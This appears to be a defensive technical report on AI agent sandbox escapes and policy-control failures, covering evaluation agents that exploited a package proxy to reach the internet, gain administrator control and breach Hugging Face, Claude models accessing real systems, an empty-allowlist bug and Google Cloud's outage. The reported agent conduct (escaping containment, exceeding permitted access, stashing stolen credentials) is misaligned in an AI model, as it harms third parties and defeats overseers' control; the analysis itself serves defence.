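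Between 10 and 13 July, agents used credentials they had found exposed on the internet, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production workers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models or datasets on its site. It had detected the intrusion through AI-assisted monitoring, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

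OpenAI began to work this out after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity linked to the proxy. On the same day, agents gained administrator control of a group of servers inside OpenAI. Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

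Flawed tasks seem to have contributed to the agents' behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through the proxy. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked.

### What GitLab's recommendations would have changed

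GitLab published four recommendations for operators of similar sandboxes on 12 August, before OpenAI released its technical report.

The recommendation to block every route that a build client never uses is a request-level rule. A build client only downloads files, so it doesn't need the proxy's administration, configuration or access token renewal functions. The rule would probably have prevented the June takeover, because agents gained administrator rights through a flaw in token renewal. GitLab describes that flaw as part of the July escape, but OpenAI's later timeline dates its use to 26 June.

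In early July, OpenAI blocked the token paths it knew to be vulnerable, but on 9 July agents obtained new tokens through another path. Their later attempts to use these tokens to gain administrator rights failed. As with the refund policies, a default-deny rule that allowed only the downloads agents needed would have been safer than a list of forbidden paths.

Another recommendation is to apply network isolation to the proxy instead of the sandbox, by limiting the proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves. This would probably have made the biggest difference on 8 July. The first outside site that agents reached after the rebuild was a public bug tracker, which an allowlist of package registries would not include. The restriction also works when nobody knows about the flaw, because it limits where the proxy can connect no matter how an agent gains control of it.

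A separate firewall would have to enforce the limit, because an agent with administrator rights over the proxy might change the proxy's settings. Even with that firewall, an agent that controlled the proxy and had an account on a public package registry might be able to send data out by publishing a package. And if OpenAI's proxy had to fetch models from Hugging Face, the allowlist would have included the company that the agents attacked.

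GitLab also recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet. This too is mainly about isolation, since it moves the boundary an operator has to defend. OpenAI's proxy was an internal service for many workloads that shared one credential. An operator who expected attacks on it would have more reason to give each workload its own credential and to run high-risk tests through a separate proxy. If the operator had given each ExploitGym run its own proxy and discarded it afterwards, agents could not have passed discoveries to later runs through it, and each would have had to find a flaw for itself.

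The remaining recommendation is to monitor the proxy for unusual traffic, which is neither a request-level rule nor isolation. Monitoring might have exposed the misuse in May. OpenAI received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but it let the evaluation continue after the first and resumed testing two days after the second. More alerts would have helped only if OpenAI had stopped the tests for longer in response. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

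### Whether a policy engine would have prevented the escape

NVIDIA's statement that its platform could have prevented the hack is hard to assess without knowing which rules the platform would have enforced. A policy engine at a tool gateway would have done little, because the agents could send requests to the package proxy from a shell. The engine would have had to check each web request between the sandbox and the proxy, as OpenShell does with its request-level rules.

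If such an engine had allowed agents only to download package lists and package files from named registries, they could not have written ordinary files to the proxy, changed its settings or installed their own extensions. These rules would have removed many of the routes that agents used between May and early July.

The engine would still have had to allow downloads, which the proxy handles with complicated code. Agents exploited flaws in that code too, on 9 July in how the proxy stored container images and on 13 July in how it processed Ruby packages. The second flaw gave them administrator control again. A very strict rule might have blocked their requests, but its author would have had to write it without knowing about the flaws.

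OpenAI describes the flaw that agents used to reach the internet in July only as involving "certain Artifactory endpoints", which isn't enough to tell whether a rule allowing only downloads would have blocked it. The rule would have worked if agents could trigger the flaw only through functions that a build client never needs, but if the flaw was in an ordinary download, the policy engine would have approved the request.

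A policy engine would not necessarily have prevented the incident, but it could have given the agents much less to attack, which might have delayed them or made them give up. The engine is also software that agents can reach, and OpenShell had a flaw that let specially written paths get past its rules. If the engine approves a harmful request, a firewall that limits the proxy's outbound connections can still block the connection the proxy then tries to make.

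### OpenAI's changes to isolation

On 20 July, OpenAI at first denied all outbound network access to workloads in this research environment and required every workload to run in a microVM. It also blocked access to the package proxy, then removed the proxy.

Removing the proxy is the most direct fix for the escape. MicroVMs alone would probably not have stopped the agents on 8 July, because the agents left through a permitted network connection. Stronger separation from the host is more relevant to the next day, when agents took control of the machine running their sandbox.

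OpenAI's longer-term design bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system. Separate layers at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster enforce the network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from opening new routes out. Its stated principle is that several overlapping, independent controls should protect each security goal, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once.

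The value of a second network control depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose two controls each have a 1% chance of failing during a test. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one test in 10,000. But if both controls allow connections to the same package proxy, one flaw in the proxy can defeat both.

As an exception, the design still lets high-risk workloads use a cached web service when a specific workflow needs it. OpenAI decides case by case whether other workloads may fetch live pages through the service. This caution is justified, because in May some agents used the existing web cache to send write requests to Hugging Face and to set up a relay there for further web requests.

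Stricter isolation can also slow down research, as OpenAI acknowledged in July about its emergency controls. Without a package proxy, an operator has to install everything a task needs before the run starts, and a missing package can make the task impossible. Impossible tasks were one reason agents looked for a way out, so operators should check that each task is solvable inside the sealed environment.

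There is little outside evidence on how well the new design works. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. They took no payment and focused mostly on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a testing partner had left it open by mistake, so the models did not need to break out of a sandbox.

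Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks partners who test models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside the sandbox. Anthropic also asks partners to verify this configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before testing begins, ideally inside a second sandbox.

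Checking the configuration would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's case, but not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's proxy. A supervised escape attempt has some chance of finding such flaws. The connection to the model's API needs the same attention, because the API is a permitted service with connections of its own.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considered much less severe. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic then disconnected its evaluations from the internet until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet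 sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

Cutting off an agent's web access is simpler than writing rules for every website. A rule that allows an agent to visit a site and submit forms can't easily distinguish a harmless form from one that should never receive test data. But agents also need to be evaluated on how they behave on the web, and a sealed sandbox limits those evaluations to copies or simulations of real sites.

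### What the missing safeguards mean for ordinary use

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests to OpenAI's public models. They also lacked the system prompts that tell agents to stay within bounds, and the "auto-review" feature, in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions. The model behind most of the intrusion was an internal research prototype that was trained for persistence and that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

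An ordinary coding agent is much less likely to attack its package proxy. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production prompt and the surrounding software could cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These are OpenAI's own results, and the reviewers were checking attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

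The incident is still relevant to companies whose agents have these safeguards. The agent that attacked the proxy on 8 May was trying to complete a spreadsheet, so an agent doesn't need a hacking task to look for a way around its network limits. That agent was also a research model in training, and OpenAI doesn't report how often a production agent would do the same. Even if safeguards cut the number of attempts per run to a hundredth, a company that runs a hundred times as many agents should expect about as many attempts in total.

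The safeguards also affect only what an agent tries to do, not what its sandbox can reach, so a prompt injection that gets past them can use the same connections. GitLab warns that automated build systems, hosted sandboxes and tool servers have the same structure as OpenAI's test environment, because they also run code behind a list of permitted services.

If the shop's agent needs only a fixed set of packages, the shop can install them in advance and take the package proxy off the allowlist. If the agent must download new packages while it works, the shop should limit the agent's requests to downloads and use a separate firewall to restrict the proxy's own connections. It should also keep customer records and payment credentials off the machine that runs the proxy, since an agent that takes over the proxy could read them.

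## Two policy failures: an empty allowlist and a blank record

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws to get past their network boundary, but a control can also fail without an attacker because of its own settings. In November 2025, researchers found that Anthropic's sandbox software failed open when its allowlist was empty, which switched off the network limits. Five months earlier, Google Cloud's policy-checking service failed closed because of blank fields in a policy record, stopping much of Google Cloud for about three hours. No AI agent was involved in Google's outage, but a company that runs many agents behind one policy engine depends on the same kind of service.

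### An empty list that allowed everything

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime restricts a program's access to files and the network without putting it in a container. Claude Code uses it to confine the commands the agent runs. Users list the permitted destinations in the `allowedDomains` setting. Anthropic documented the strictest value as "Empty array = no network access."

In versions before 0.0.16, an empty list left the network open. In simplified form, this code made the decision:

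```js
const allowedDomains = config.allowedDomains ?? []
const needsNetworkRestriction = allowedDomains.length > 0
```

The first line replaces a missing list with an empty one, so the program can't distinguish a user who chose to allow no destinations from one who never configured the network. The second line turns on the restriction only if the list has at least one entry, so an empty list left it off on both macOS and Linux.

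| `allowedDomains` | Intended result | Result before 0.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| not set | open network | open network |
| `[]` | no network | open network |
| `["example.com"]` | only example.com | only example.com |

The real code first checked whether the sandbox needed a filtering proxy. With an empty list, it didn't, because the proxy would have had nothing to permit. But the code then used that result to decide whether to restrict the network at all. Anthropic's fix separated the two decisions. The sandbox now restricts the network whenever the user has configured it, and starts the proxy only if the list has entries. An empty list therefore blocks all network access.

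Before the fix, deleting the last domain from the allowlist gave the agent access to the whole internet. Millstone and colleagues proved that their proxy is monotonic, meaning that adding a restriction can never widen access, so the same failure cannot occur there. A developer can test a sandbox for the same property by removing entries one at a time and checking that no new destination becomes reachable.

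Suppose the shop used Claude Code to sort complaints offline and set the allowlist to `[]`. An instruction hidden in a complaint could have made the agent upload customer records to any server, and the shop would have seen no error. A security researcher who tested Claude Code 2.0.50 with this setting could contact outside servers, scan the internal network and send data out.

### The severity score and the disclosure

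The GitHub user bendrucker raised the flaw on 18 November. Three days later, the researcher who had tested Claude Code reported it to Anthropic independently. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November and released a corrected Claude Code, version 2.0.55, on 26 November. In early December, it published the flaw under a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability.

The official severity is low. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives a score of 2.3 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 1.8 under a newer version of the scoring system. The 2.3 score is based on the assumptions that an attacker needs local access and high privileges, and that the flaw exposes little confidential data.

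Those assumptions fit prompt injection badly. Someone who plants text in a complaint needs no account on the shop's machine, because the agent already runs there. How much data the attacker can get depends on what the agent can read. But the flaw does no harm until something makes the agent misbehave, and it affected only users whose allowlist was empty. The score still seems too low for those users, since they had asked for complete isolation and received none.

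The researcher also objected to how Anthropic disclosed the flaw. Anthropic assigned the CVE to the library alone, reasoning that the root cause was there, and published no security advisory for Claude Code. The release notes for version 2.0.55 described the change as a fix to "proxy DNS resolution" and did not mention security. The researcher pointed out that people who look up Claude Code's vulnerabilities won't find this one. By contrast, when a flaw in the web library React also affected Next.js, a framework built on it, the developers of both published advisories.

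Assigning a CVE to the component that contains the bug is defensible, and a scanner can find the library in projects that list it as a dependency. But people who install Claude Code as a finished product may never have heard of sandbox-runtime. The complaint about the release notes is stronger. Updating fixes the flaw but doesn't undo any earlier leak, and users who saw only a note about DNS had no reason to search their logs for unexpected connections or replace credentials that the sandboxed code could read.

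### A blank record at Google Cloud

Programs use Google Cloud by sending API requests. A service called Service Control helps check that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Every region runs its own copy of the service with its own database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied policy data to all regions within seconds.

Google's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), traces the outage to quota-checking code added on 29 May 2025. Engineers released the code region by region and saw no problems, because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June at about 10:45 Pacific time, an automated update added a policy record with blank fields. Service Control crashed when the new code tried to use the missing data. In every region, it restarted, hit the same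 error and crashed again.

| Approximate time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause |
| 25 minutes | A switch that disables the new check is ready |
| 40 minutes | The switch is in place everywhere, and smaller regions begin to recover |
| 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovers in us-central1, the slowest region |
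| 7½ hours | The last affected product recovers |

The region us-central1 took longer to recover because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all needed. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

Customers' API requests failed with 503 ("service unavailable") errors. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but customers often couldn't start, change or inspect anything. Google listed more than 70 affected products, including its access-management service, Gmail and Google Drive. Kyrala's *Incident Review* (2025) records a top-severity incident of 2 hours 56 minutes at GitLab, whose build machines and package registry use Google Cloud. Ventrata reported trouble with web orders and payments on its own service in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The outage also took down Google's status page,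 which delayed the first notice.

Nothing in Google's report suggests that anyone had chosen to refuse all requests if a quota record was faulty. Service Control crashed before it could return an answer, so the requests that needed one failed. A system can therefore fail closed because nobody planned for the fault.

### What Google lacked and what it promised

Several ordinary safeguards could have prevented the outage or made it smaller. Error handling would have let Service Control reject the blank record and keep running. According to Google, a feature flag, which keeps new code off until engineers enable it for chosen projects, would have exposed the bug in testing. Google released its code in stages but sent policy data everywhere at once, so the staged release did not protect against a bad record.

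The slow recovery in us-central1 had a different cause, the lack of "randomized exponential backoff". With this technique, a program that fails to connect waits a random time before trying again, and the typical wait grows after each failure. This spreads out requests from restarting copies so that they don't all reach the database at once.

Google had an emergency switch for the new check, and it worked. Engineers used it to make the check fail open manually.

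After the outage, Google froze changes to Service Control and manual policy updates until it had fixed the system. It promised to roll out global data in stages, with time to detect problems, even when the business wants changes to apply almost instantly. It also promised to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default, add backoff, and keep its monitoring and status pages running when the rest of Google Cloud is down. The largest change is to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so it can still serve API requests when one check fails.

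Failing open is a good choice for quotas. If a quota check is down for an hour, some customers may exceed their allowance, which Google can correct later. Failing open would be dangerous for authorisation because strangers could then read customers' data, but Google's promise does not distinguish between quota checks and authorisation checks.

Other companies can also use Service Control for their own APIs. If their servers can't reach Service Control, Google Cloud lets them either ignore the problem or return a 503 error. But if Service Control replies with an internal error, which typically means it has a bug, the server should pass an error on to its client. The same bug could therefore have different effects, depending on whether Service Control crashes or sends an error.

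### Controls that switch off quietly

Google's engineers began working on the outage within two minutes because customers' requests were failing everywhere. When a control fails open, work continues and often nobody notices the failure. An undefined value in a Rego deny rule can cause this kind of failure, as can OpenShell's audit default. Several widely used products have similar gaps.

GitLab runs some of its coding agents on build machines and confines them with Anthropic's sandbox-runtime. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the software is missing or can't create a sandbox, the agent runs without one and a warning appears in the job's log. The agent then runs without the network allowlist, the block on reading SSH keys or the limits on writing files. It can contact anything the build machine can reach, even if an administrator has set a list of permitted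 domains.

Administrators can now require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox is unavailable. But GitLab checks availability by looking for a command called `srt` in the job. A project that supplies its own container image or set-up script can give that name to any program, so GitLab warns that the requirement can't guarantee isolation for such projects. It recommends restricting outbound traffic separately, for example with a firewall on the build machine.

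GitHub has a central settings file for its coding assistant, Copilot. On 25 September 2026, it released a validator for this file because, it said, malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced" (quoted in *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* by the consultancy Convective). So a misplaced comma could have removed a limit without the administrator knowing.

GitHub handles these cases well in other places. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, leaving out the list of permitted MCP servers allows all of them, while an empty list blocks all except the built-in ones. Anthropic's code lost this distinction. If an administrator tries to disable the mode that skips approvals but enters a value that Copilot's command-line client doesn't recognise, the client disables the mode anyway.

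However, turning on Copilot's sandbox doesn't always make it mandatory. A command-line client on an unsupported machine can ignore a sandbox setting from GitHub's server unless the administrator also sets `failIfUnavailable`. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* states that when a company distributes the settings file itself, the file doesn't restrict machines that never receive it. GitHub (2026) describes any client outside the policy as a gap.

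Kubernetes can send a proposed cluster change to an outside checker, called an admission webhook, before accepting it. OPA Gatekeeper is one such checker and evaluates policies written in Rego. If the webhook doesn't respond, an explicit setting called `failurePolicy` determines whether Kubernetes accepts the change unchecked (`Ignore`) or rejects it (`Fail`).

Gatekeeper has traditionally shipped with `Ignore` and relied on periodic audits to find violations afterwards. This works tolerably for a forbidden container, which an operator can remove an hour later, but an audit can't undo an agent's upload of customer records. `Fail` is also risky, because if Gatekeeper goes down, Kubernetes may reject the changes needed to restart it unless the operator has exempted them.

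### When two controls share a file

A common response to such faults is to add a second control. As with OpenAI's network limits, its value depends on how independent it is of the first. Two independent controls that each fail 1% of the time fail together 0.01% of the time, but if all their failures come from mistakes in a settings file they share, they fail together about 1% of the time.

Most real systems fall somewhere between. If p is each control's failure rate and s is the share of failures that come from the common file, the chance that both fail is roughly

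sp + ((1 − s)p)²

The first term covers mistakes in the file, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1%, the results are:

| Share of failures from the common file | Both controls fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

Even if the file causes only a tenth of the failures, the two controls fail together about 11 times as often as independent controls would. An operator would therefore usually gain more by removing this common cause than by making either control slightly more reliable.

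Google's regions shared a cause of failure that was easy to miss. Each region had its own servers and database, which protects against a fire or a power cut, but all of them read the same record within seconds. BTW Media therefore considers the architecture, rather than the narrow bug, the main failure.

Controls can fail together even when they don't share a settings file. In GitLab's sandbox, the file and network rules are separate, but none of them applies if `srt` doesn't start. Sandboxes that share a library can also fail together. A team that uses Claude Code on its laptops and sandbox-runtime on its build servers appears to have two sandboxes, but before the fix, an empty allowlist would have opened both.

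That bug probably would not have affected GitLab's own agents, though only by luck. Under GitLab's current defaults, nobody can remove a few of the domains on their allowlist, so it is never empty.

Independent controls also have a drawback that the table doesn't show. Suppose both controls fail closed and each wrongly stops work 1% of the time. Together they wrongly stop work 1.99% of the time if their faults are unrelated, but only 1% if all their faults have the same cause. A second independent control therefore makes leaks much rarer but nearly doubles the interruptions. That is worthwhile for an agent that can send money, but perhaps not for one that formats reports.

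### Failing open or closed, by action

Whether a control should fail open or closed depends on what the action can do while the check is down. It matters whether someone can undo the action, how quickly the damage can grow, and what a delay would cost. For the shop's agent, reasonable choices would be:

| Action | When the check is unavailable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Refuse, or hold it for a person | The shop can pay a late refund but may not recover a wrong one |
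| Send data to an outside host | Refuse | Nobody can recall the data |
| Read a customer's file | Refuse, and let staff handle urgent cases | The file may contain private data or a prompt injection |
| Look up public delivery times | Allow and log | The information is harmless |
| Exceed a usage quota | Allow up to a fixed emergency limit | The shop can correct the excess later |
| Stop an agent or revoke its credentials | Allow staff to do it | A refusal would prolong the harm |

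Suppose the shop normally pays 40 refunds an hour and its policy engine is down for three hours. If refunds fail closed, about 120 customers wait. If they fail open and a manipulated agent issues one $5,000 refund a minute, the shop loses $900,000. That loss is much less likely than the delay, but it would have to be very unlikely for failing open to make sense.

Failing open also gives attackers a reason to break the control, and an agent may break it by accident. OpenAI's agents made their package proxy unavailable through heavy use, and a policy engine can be overloaded in the same way. If the engine fails open, agents that overload it with requests are no longer bound by its rules.

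The case for failing open is stronger when refusing a request does harm and nobody can take over. Google's customers had no other way to send their requests, nearly all of which were legitimate. A shop can ask its staff to pay urgent refunds by hand if its agent is blocked. Failing closed is therefore less disruptive for many agents than for a cloud provider, at least until a company has more agents than its staff can cover for.

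The choice is less stark if the control limits how far a fault spreads. Service Control could have refused only the requests that depended on the blank record. Or it could have rejected the record and kept using the last valid policy, as an OPA server does when it can't get a new bundle.

An outdated policy can keep a revoked permission in force, so GitHub lets companies choose whether to rely on a saved copy. By default, Copilot's command-line client can use a saved copy of the central settings, but administrators can require a fresh download at every start. With that requirement on, Copilot in the editor VS Code stays blocked until the download succeeds. The requirement makes sense for people who handle sensitive code but is inconvenient for anyone with an unreliable internet connection.

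### What would have caught the two failures

If a schema had made the blank fields in Google's record mandatory, a check before copying would have rejected the record. The same check would have accepted Anthropic's empty list, which was a valid value. Cedar Analysis and similar tools wouldn't have caught Anthropic's mistake either, because they examine what a policy means, and the mistake was in the program that applied it.

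The direct way to find Anthropic's mistake was to set the allowlist to `[]`, try to connect to an outside server from inside the sandbox, and check that the attempt failed. The test has to use the settings the agent will run with. A developer who tested only a list containing `example.com` would have seen the sandbox block every other site and concluded that it worked.

Convective recommends having the agent try to read a forbidden folder, contact a blocked domain and use a credential that it shouldn't have. It advises keeping these attempts in a script and running them after every change, since a tool update can disable a rule without warning. An operator could also run the script each time a sandbox starts and refuse to launch the agent if any attempt succeeds.

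Each forbidden request in these tests should be paired with a similar permitted one that must succeed, because a forbidden request also fails when the network is disconnected. During Google's outage, a test that expected refusals would have passed.

If Google had sent the record to one small region and waited half an hour, only that region would have had crashes, and engineers would have known the cause before sending the record to others. GitHub similarly advises companies to try new Copilot settings on a small group of devices first.

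Staged release works best for failures that people notice. Users in a trial group would not have complained about an empty list that left the network open, so a trial also needs test requests that the policy must refuse. Staged release also delays urgent restrictions, so a company needs a faster route for changes such as revoking a stolen credential. That route should accept only simple, well-tested changes, because a restriction with a faulty record can stop every service at once.

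**Separate owners for separate layers.** Suppose the developers configure the agent's sandbox, and the network team runs a firewall outside it with its own allowlist. If the developers' empty allowlist opens the sandbox, the firewall still blocks connections to unknown servers. GitLab recommends an outside firewall because it also provides protection when the sandbox never starts.

Even with separate teams, the same mistake can reach both lists if the teams copy their rules from one template, or if a script generates the firewall's list from the sandbox's file. Two lists also become inconsistent over time, and a developer whose connection fails has to find out which one blocked it. A small team may reasonably keep its detailed rules in one file and give the outer firewall a short, fixed list that rarely changes. The shop's complaint-sorting agent needs no list if it runs with a local model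 on a machine with no network connection.
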